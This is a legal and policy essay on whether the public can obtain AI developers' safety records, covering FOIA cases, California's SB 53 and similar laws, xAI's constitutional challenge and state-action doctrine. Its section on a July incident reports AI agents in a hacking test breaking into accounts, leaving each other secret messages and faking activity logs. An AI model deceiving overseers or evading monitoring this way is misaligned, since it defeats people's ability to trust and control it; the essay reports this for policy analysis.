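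An earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), covered more agencies over a later period, using data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. Procedural constraints seemed, if anything, to speed rules up, although this effect weakened and might reverse as a proposal got older. These constraints include more than judicial review, and the data begin after the courts had become stricter, so the study can't compare agencies before and after that change.

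Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in the Interior study undermined the theory. He objected to its choice of department, its dividing line between periods and its standard for what counts as slow. A shorter piece from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, also called *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, proposes two other standards: whether agencies meet the deadlines Congress sets for rules, which they rarely do, and whether people who know the agencies well think delay is a problem, which many do. Missed deadlines are good evidence that agencies are slower than Congress wants, but weaker evidence that the courts cause the delay, because Congress can set unrealistic deadlines or provide too few staff to meet them.

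The more serious difficulty is that the Interior study measures delay only from the date an agency publishes its proposal. Suppose an agency used to spend one year preparing a proposal and another year finishing the rule. If stricter courts made it spend three years preparing, the whole process would take twice as long, but the measured delay would still be one year. Thorough preparation might even shorten the measured part, which could explain some of the apparent acceleration in the 2010 study. The data also leave out rules that officials never dared to propose.

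A count of rules also gives a minor change to hunting regulations the same weight as a costly national safety standard. Yackee and Yackee accept that particular rules may have suffered badly, and give the workplace-safety agency's long, unsuccessful attempt to set ergonomics standards as a possible example. They argue that such cases are poor evidence about the average rule. This is fair, but companies have the most reason to fight the few large, disputed rules, and the average rule is a poor guide to those.

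William Jordan examined 71 cases in which courts had remanded agency rules and found that review had not significantly stopped agencies from pursuing their goals, according to Jotwell, a website where law professors review recent scholarship. A summary of Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) says that judicial scrutiny can improve an agency's reasoning but may also discourage it from attempting complex rules. His evidence is stronger on what happens after an agency loses in court than on whether review discourages rulemaking, because his cases include only rules that agencies had already issued.

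More recently, Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders from all 50 states, where agencies face many of the same constraints as federal ones. The answers suggest that state agencies still issue numerous rules. A survey can cover work that never became a published proposal, but agency leaders may not want to admit that they gave up on a rule for fear of a lawsuit.

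It is also uncertain how much the official standard of review affects who wins. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* cites evidence that judges' "hard look" at agencies is often not very strict in practice. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of US litigation going back to 1875, raises the possibility that the rules on how far judges should defer to agencies do not affect case outcomes. If so, a legislature that tells judges to be stricter or more lenient may not change the results much, although officials who believe the standard matters could still prepare differently.

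## Requesting AI developers' records under freedom-of-information law

OpenAI does not have to answer a public request for the test plan behind the July incident, because the US Freedom of Information Act applies only to federal agencies. Freedom-of-information laws in most other countries also cover only public bodies. A requester can still ask an agency for records that a developer has given it. A few laws also apply directly to private bodies, though they were written with polluters and utilities in mind.

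### Records the government never collected

The leading American case is about the diabetes pill tolbutamide. University doctors spent years comparing diabetes treatments with about $15 million in federal grants, and reported that patients taking tolbutamide died of heart disease more often than others. The Food and Drug Administration relied on their findings when it proposed a warning label. Other doctors doubted the result and asked for the raw data on more than 1,000 patients. The researchers refused, so the critics filed a freedom-of-information request with the federal health department.

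The grants gave the department the right to read the data and even to take permanent custody of them, but it had never done so. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), seven Supreme Court justices held that the data were therefore not "agency records". The Act covers records that an agency has obtained, and a right to obtain other records doesn't bring them under it. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, dissented because he thought the public should be able to examine data that the government had paid for and relied on.

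Congress later softened this rule for some federally funded research that agencies use in making regulations. But a developer that pays for its own safety tests has no grant, so *Forsham* applies to it in full. When a government tester reads a developer's logs on the developer's own computers and takes no copies, nobody can obtain those logs through the Act, even if the tester had a contractual right to copy them. People can request the tester's own notes and scores, because a government employee wrote them. A developer worried about later requests therefore has a reason to let officials read its records without copying them, and officials who accept limit what the public can obtain.

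### What the testing bodies hold

In August 2024, the US government's testing centre, part of the Department of Commerce, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements, the centre's emails with the companies and its test results are all agency records. Exemption 4 lets the centre withhold material that a company customarily keeps private. If the centre and a company sign a formal cooperative research agreement, the Federal Technology Transfer Act also lets the centre keep some of the joint results secret for up to five years.

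According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Whether the Act covers that office's records depends on which office it is. The Act covers the Office of the National Cyber Director (*FOIA and Legal*), for example, but that office does not handle requests for the separate White House Office, which houses the president's closest staff. On the same day as *Forsham*, the Supreme Court held that the Act does not reach those advisers. A requester could still ask the centre for any written report it produced, but advice given by telephone might leave no record.

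Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the British Act applies to it. Section 41, the absolute exemption for confidences, covers only information that an authority obtained from someone else. In 2006, a tribunal ordered Derry City Council, which owned an airport, to release the terms of its agreement with Ryanair. The tribunal held that the council had not "obtained" the terms from the airline, because the two had negotiated them. The same reasoning should apply to a testing agreement between the institute and a developer, and to most of what the institute's staff write about a model. The institute would then have to rely on the exemptions for commercial interests or national security and show that the public interest favoured secrecy. Anything that came from GCHQ would stay secret regardless of the public interest.

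In the European Union, the AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. It is part of the European Commission, so Regulation 1049/2001 gives people access to its documents, including those companies have sent it. But Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of information it obtains under the Act, particularly trade secrets and source code. The Commission must do this in accordance with EU law, which includes Regulation 1049/2001, so Article 78 is hard to read as a complete ban on release. It does, however, give the AI Office a strong argument for refusing requests.

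An agency can decide to release company files even when the company objects, as the European Medicines Agency has done. When someone requested the clinical study report for Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' approved drug for a muscle-wasting disease, the agency decided to release it with limited redactions. PTC objected that the whole report was confidential. Another company, MSD Animal Health, tried to stop the agency from releasing toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

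The EU's Court of Justice ruled against both companies in January 2020, although its Advocate General, who advises the judges, had recommended the opposite. The court held that an agency may presume that releasing a certain category of document would do harm, but doesn't have to. If the agency examines the documents individually, a company that wants secrecy must point to particular passages and explain how their release would foreseeably damage it, and a general fear that rivals will benefit is not enough.

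A developer's safety report closely resembles a clinical study report. Both describe a company's tests of its own product, and outsiders want both to check whether the product is as safe as the company claims. Even so, I don't expect these rulings to lead the AI Office to release much.

The medicines agency already had a policy of openness and had finished deciding on both products. The AI Office, by contrast, may supervise a model for years, so it could ask the courts to presume that disclosure would cause harm, as they do for merger files. The Regulation's exception for public security applies even when the public interest favours disclosure, so a report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon would probably stay secret.

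California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and exempts those reports from the state's public-records law. It also exempts reports from employees and the risk assessments of internal model use that large developers send to the office. The exemptions don't depend on whether releasing a particular report would do harm or serve the public interest. The public instead gets an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

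The legislature was concerned that releasing such reports could endanger public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report while a security flaw remains open, but a weaker one years later, when a delayed release could have served both purposes.

### The White House framework

*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* is the best test so far of what a request can obtain. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026 in response to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a powerful model before release. Selected "trusted partners" would then get the model before the general public.

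Officials finished the framework by the start of August and showed it to companies they had invited to the White House. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that they did not plan to publish it. The order classified the benchmark for choosing which models to cover, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that it did not classify the framework.

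Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sent requests to four agencies on 7 August. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the companies involved and the framework's legal authority. It also asked about the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse through which companies share information about software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for any developer's test results.

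Three weeks later, no agency had produced a record. The Office of the National Cyber Director had replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The group sued on 1 September. It asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to hand over the records, with a *Vaughn* index of anything withheld, by the end of the month (Protect Democracy, 2026). It wanted the records while they could still be useful, arguing in its *Complaint* (2026) that new models were already going through the review and that Congress was about to decide whether to renew the legal protections on which GOLD EAGLE depended.

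By 15 September, the lawsuit had led the White House science office to release 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of interest blacked out, though he learned the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussion. On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, GOLD EAGLE's terms, the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes.

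The main reply came on 30 October, 12 weeks after the request. The cyber director's office, answering for all four agencies, withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. It claimed that it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what the office listed in its index:

| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
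|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI laboratories naming trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

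The claims differ a lot in strength, and the one for withholding the draft executive order is probably the strongest. Officials wrote the draft nine days before the president signed the final version, and it includes a discussion of legal authority with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. Exemption 5 exists to protect such documents. But the government also identified this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If that is all the agencies have, either they never wrote a final account of their legal basis or their search missed it.

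The office's case for withholding the framework looks weaker. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified records, and an unnamed White House official told Axios in August that the document was unclassified. The office now claims that releasing it could cause "grave damage" to national security. Both statements could be true, since classification rules have allowed senior officials to classify a document after someone requests it. The framework may quote the classified benchmark, but the office could black out that part and release the rest.

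For Exemption 3, the office relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. A seven-page set of procedures written by officials doesn't obviously fit that description.

Exemption 5 is more complicated. Sam Hammond, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, filed his own request for the framework and argued that the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege", according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). That is too broad, because the presidential communications privilege can protect papers in an agency's files and, unlike the deliberative process privilege, can cover final decisions. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely within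 the government. In the framework's case, officials had shown it to private companies.

The office has a better argument for withholding the messages about trusted partners. It says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted, and businesses commonly keep such lists private. Still, the government chose which customers to approve, and Exemption 4 protects information obtained from a company, not the government's own decisions. A judge might let the office withhold the names but order it to release the rest of each message. The earliest message is from 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

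Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would reveal little about how developers make safety decisions. It would show what the government asks of developers and who gets early access. Anyone who then wanted a developer's submission would have to file a new request, and the framework could make that request harder. Axios reported that the framework was supposed to include confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. After *Argus Leader*, a government promise of privacy helps to exempt a company's information from disclosure, and the unpublished framework may contain such a promise for developers' submissions.

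Records that the government creates for itself may be easier to get. Officials planned to keep detailed logs of who had access to the models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Those logs would be agency records under *Forsham*, and a requester could use them to check how many people had access to a model, even if the agency withheld the names for security reasons.

### South Africa's right to company records

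South Africa's constitution guarantees access to information held by "another person", including a private body, when someone needs it to exercise or protect a right. Section 50 of the Promotion of Access to Information Act puts this into practice. A person requesting a private body's record must show that it is "required for the exercise or protection of any rights", follow the Act's procedure, and overcome any ground for refusal. Someone requesting a record from a public body doesn't have to give a reason.

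The Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance, a campaign group, used section 50 to request records from the steelmaker ArcelorMittal. It asked for the environmental master plan for the company's Vanderbijlpark steelworks, which dealt with pollution at the site and how to clean it up, and for records about a nearby waste site. ArcelorMittal replied that the group had not shown that it needed the documents to protect any right, and accused it of trying to set itself up as a parallel regulator.

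The Supreme Court of Appeal ordered the company to release the records in November 2014. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to an environment that isn't harmful to their health, and its environmental law encourages the public to help protect that environment. A campaign group that wanted to check on a major polluter was therefore acting as the law encouraged, and the judges wrote that "there is no room for secrecy" in such circumstances.

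Other requesters have found the test harder to meet. In an earlier case, the same court read "required" to mean that the record must offer a substantial advantage or meet some element of need. In 2006, it refused a widow's request for a report on nursing at the private hospital where her husband had died. She planned to sue the hospital, and most of the judges thought she should get the report through discovery after she sued.

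A company can also refuse to release trade secrets and other commercial information, but the Act does not let it use its own commercial interests to withhold product testing results that would reveal a serious public safety risk. This exception does not cover preliminary work on how to run a test. If a developer found that its model could help someone make a weapon, the exception might cover that result but would not cover early notes on designing the evaluation.

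Suppose a similar law applied to OpenAI after the July incident. A person whose account the models had broken into could claim a right to privacy and ask for the memo on whether the test environment was secure. She would have to explain what the memo would add to the technical report OpenAI had already published. If she only wanted it for a lawsuit, a judge might tell her to sue first.

A requester who worried about the next model but had not been harmed by the last one would have a harder case. The steel campaigners in *ArcelorMittal* could rely on an explicit right to a safe environment and on laws that gave the public a role in enforcing it. Someone concerned about AI would have to rely on a broader right, such as the right to life, and show how a particular document would help to protect it. A court could accept that argument, but it would have to go further than the court did in *ArcelorMittal*.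 South African judges would also have trouble enforcing an order for records kept in San Francisco.

### When a British company counts as public

In Britain, ministers can extend the Freedom of Information Act to a private body by designating it. The body must appear to exercise "functions of a public nature" or provide, under contract with a public authority, a service that is the authority's own function. Ministers have rarely used the power. In 2011 they designated the Association of Chief Police Officers, the Financial Ombudsman Service and UCAS, which handles university applications, and in 2015 they added Network Rail, which runs the railway tracks.

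Training a model and selling access to it do not look like public functions in this sense. Ministers would have a stronger case for designating a developer that ran a service for a government department, but the designation could cover only that service. The developer's decision to release a model to everyone else would remain outside the Act.

Environmental information has its own disclosure rules, which came from EU law and automatically cover some private companies. Fish Legal, which represents anglers, asked two English water companies about sewage discharges and related matters, and Emily Shirley asked a third about sewer capacity. The companies, privatised in 1989, replied that they were not public authorities.

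In *Fish Legal v Information Commissioner* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company counts as a public authority if the law entrusts it with public services and gives it powers to perform them that private parties don't normally have. A company also counts if the state controls it so closely that it has no real autonomy in providing environmental public services. A British tribunal applied this test in 2015 and found that the water companies qualified because they could force landowners to sell land, make byelaws and ban hosepipe use.

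OpenAI has no comparable powers. The test in *Fish Legal* is what the law allows a company to do to others, not how much harm the company could cause, so OpenAI does not meet it just because it can endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Even a developer that met the test would have to release only environmental information, such as how much water and energy its data centres use.

South Africa's law would therefore be a better model than Britain's for a legislature that wanted to give people a right to developers' safety records, because access under it depends on why the requester needs a record, not on whether the company resembles a government. Requesters would still have to know what to ask for. OpenAI's published framework names the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, so an outsider could request either one. But few people outside the company could have asked what on-call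 staff decided on 27 June, because most did not know there had been an alert.

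## Laws that require AI developers to publish safety information

Mandatory publication laws require developers to publish specified information without being asked. Outsiders do not need to know what to request, because the legislature decides in advance what every developer must disclose. California imposed such a duty on frontier developers in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of it.

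These laws can require developers to disclose their policies, their test results or the reasoning behind their decisions. For example, a developer might have a policy of holding back any model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a new model might do well on a test of that ability. If executives released the model anyway, their reasoning might be that the test was unreliable. The American laws mostly cover policies and results.

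### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, are large frontier developers and have heavier duties.

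The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the one for severe harm in OpenAI's own framework. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

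### What developers publish, and what only the state sees

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from its internal use of a model. Each developer sets its own thresholds. An analysis by the California State Assembly found that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

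When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can publish all this on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object before the release. Developers don't have to publish a transparency report on a model they never release.

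Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries matter because frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release, according to *Scaling Securely*, from the think tank IAPS. Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's public-records law doesn't apply to any of these reports.

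| Duty under SB 53 | Who sees it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Policy |
| Justification for changing the framework | Public | Reasoning about the policy |
| Summaries of risk assessments and results at release | Public | Results |
| Justification for redactions | Public | Reasoning about secrecy |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | State | Results |
| Critical safety incident reports | State | Results |

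A developer therefore has to explain why it changed its policy or blacked out a passage, but it doesn't have to explain why it released a model. Suppose a model's safeguards fail in 2% of attempts to get weapons advice. The developer's safety panel votes three to two for release, and the chief executive goes ahead because a rival is about to launch. The transparency report would have to summarise the assessment and its results, probably including the 2% failure rate. It could leave out the vote, the dissenters' argument and the rival's planned launch.

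The dissenters could take their argument to the state. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who work on catastrophic risks for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger that such a risk poses to the public. The law does not similarly protect employees who tell a journalist.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The required description resembles a *Vaughn* index, but SB 53 gives the public no procedure for challenging a redaction before a judge.

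The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could expose more of developers' internal reasoning than the publication duties do, because the state would have to prove a violation by comparing what the company said with what its staff knew.

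Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so their duties under this part of the law carry no fine. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A confidentiality clause in a federal testing agreement could therefore override a duty to publish if the agreement is a binding contract.

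### How New York, Illinois and the European Union differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's survey of frontier AI rules, *United States*. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Its publication duties are otherwise close to California's.

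Illinois adopted its own law, SB 315, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as substantially modelled on the other two. The main difference is that from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The auditor's report must explain each departure from the law and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary.

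An audit like this could show an outsider some of a developer's reasoning. If a company's framework requires a panel to review the safeguards before release, the auditor will probably ask for the panel's papers and may discover that it met too late or had no evidence. But if the panel met on time and approved weak safeguards, the company may still have complied, and the law requires the auditor to assess compliance, not whether the decision was sound.

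The developer also picks and pays the auditor. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that such contracts can create a conflict of interest. In September 2026, California passed two laws to limit such conflicts. They set independence rules for AI auditors and forbid them to evaluate their own earlier work. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

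The European Union asks developers to explain more of their reasoning than any of the three states does. Its AI Act places the heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. They can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply.

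Under the code, a signatory must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to go ahead. This report is the closest equivalent in any of these laws to an agency's decision record. But signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

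| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, by type of harm |
| Annual compliance audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
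| Who receives the reasons for a release | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, though an auditor may see them | AI Office |

### The July incident fell outside SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. But SB 53 itself gives officials few ways to check those claims. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a developer or demand its files. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined that office, and another has joined Anthropic.

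The office also didn't consider the Hugging Face attack reportable. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury;
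- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three don't seem to fit, since the attack caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion of damage. The fourth is less clear. Independent investigators reported in late August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. The state would still have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow spoke before the investigators published their report, so he may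 not have known about the faked logs. His office also told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Even if OpenAI had owed the state a report, the public could not have requested it. The company also did not owe a transparency report on the unreleased research prototype. Outsiders learned what happened from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. Those investigators agreed to cover only 18 days of events, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

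The law excludes most near misses because it covers only incidents that cause deaths, injuries or enormous losses. Reports of near misses would let the state learn about a danger before anyone is hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

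OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The July attack fits that description well, but monitoring alone wouldn't inform the public. In November, Newsom released recommendations that went further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, expand incident reporting and let officials order an emergency shutdown.

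### The Midas Project's allegation

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own rules and then makes them binding. OpenAI's framework under the law, the Frontier Governance Framework, commits the company to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier determines the precautions.

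Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, without giving risk tiers in any of their system cards. The cards used the company's older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

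OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document described how its practices matched particular legal requirements. This reply explains why the system cards use the older framework, but not what happened to the loss-of-control assessment. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it may have left required results out of its transparency reports. If it never assigned them, it may have broken its own framework. OpenAI's internal records would show which of these happened, if either did.

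The allegation shows that publication can help outsiders hold a company to its commitments. The Midas Project found the discrepancy by comparing public documents, without a leak. It can't sue OpenAI, though, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

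Developers may respond to accusations like this by promising less. The public can see much more easily that a company has broken a commitment to four sets of risk tiers than a commitment to "appropriate assessment." Ziosi and colleagues list the frameworks' level of detail as one of the main choices in implementing the law. Unless the state sets a minimum level of detail, the law gives the most careful drafters an incentive to be vague.

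### Compelled speech and trade secrets

Developers can also argue that the Constitution protects them from having to publish. The main test of this argument so far is *X.AI v. Bonta*, which concerns a different California law, Assembly Bill 2013. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and how they cleaned it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025, just before the law took effect.

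xAI's first argument is about property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this can protect trade secrets. xAI says that its choice of training data is a trade secret, which would lose its value once rivals could read about it.

*Monsanto* also offers California a good answer to a takings claim. Pesticide makers had to submit test data to a federal agency before they could sell their products. The Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if the law had guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted them. But it found no taking of data that Monsanto submitted after Congress had provided for the release of health and safety data, because the company then knew the terms of approval. A developer that launches a model after a disclosure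 law takes effect likewise knows the disclosure terms in advance.

The comparison is imperfect because California doesn't grant AI developers a licence in return for the information. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led to the publication of cigarette makers' ingredient lists. The lead opinion rejected the state's argument that it could offer permission to sell cigarettes as a benefit in exchange for the companies' secrets.

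California also argued that Assembly Bill 2013 requires only a high-level summary, which a company can write without giving away secrets. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too generally and hadn't shown that its data or cleaning methods were unusual.

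xAI's second argument relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what somebody must say, so the state has to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. They are more lenient if the law only makes a business disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), such a rule needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate state interest and must not be unduly burdensome.

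xAI wanted strict scrutiny. California replied that the law asks for plain facts about a commercial product, which customers can use when choosing between models. Bernal thought xAI was unlikely to win this argument either, and the company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers California. The appeal concerns only his refusal to suspend the law, so the judges could decide it on xAI's thin evidence without settling the constitutional questions.

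A broader ruling would affect SB 53, because that law also makes companies publish information they might prefer to keep private. The property argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. The speech argument may be stronger, because a company's view of whether its model poses a catastrophic risk is partly a judgment, while the size of a dataset is a fact.

The Ninth Circuit has been suspicious of laws that require companies to express judgments. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful material, even though the reports would have gone only to the state. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. But both laws pressured companies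 to restrict what their users could lawfully say or see, whereas a test of whether a model can help someone make nerve gas has much less to do with public debate.

A more recent case gives California some support. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that required drug companies to report pricing information to the state, including the factors behind large price increases. The court also rejected the industry's argument that the law was, on its face, an unconstitutional taking of trade secrets. California could argue that a state may likewise require AI developers to report their reasons for releasing a model.

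A legislature that wanted developers' reasoning would probably face less First Amendment risk if it asked for facts about a safety decision: who made it, what evidence they had, whether anyone objected, and what conditions they set. A duty to write a public defence of the decision would look more like compelled opinion. *NetChoice* suggests that having developers send the defence privately to a regulator instead wouldn't avoid this problem.

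## Whether courts could review a developer's decision as they review an agency's

Even the strictest publication laws let developers keep most of their reasons for a release from the public. Judicial review is the usual way to make an agency defend its reasons, but the Administrative Procedure Act covers only an "authority of the Government of the United States", so it doesn't cover OpenAI. A claimant could still argue that the company should count as part of the government, or challenge any action the government itself took on the release.

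### When an American company counts as the state

The US Constitution restrains governments, not companies, but courts will apply it to a private body whose conduct amounts to state action. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez tested this rule when they sued the Manhattan Neighborhood Network, a non-profit that New York City had chosen to run public-access television channels. The network had shown a film the two producers made criticising it, but later suspended them from its facilities. They claimed that it had punished them for their speech.

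In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment did not bind a private network that ran Manhattan's public access channels. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a private body can be a state actor if it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, if the government compels its action, or if the government acts jointly with it. Running elections meets the first test, but supplying electricity does not. The city had picked the network and the state regulated it heavily, but neither fact made it a state actor. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor and three colleagues thought the city had handed its responsibility for the channels to the network, along with the duty to respect free speech.

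A decision to release a model would almost certainly fail the public-function test. Governments license drugs and aircraft, but manufacturers decide whether to offer them, and no American government has had the exclusive power to decide which software is safe to release. The number of people a decision could hurt does not affect the result.

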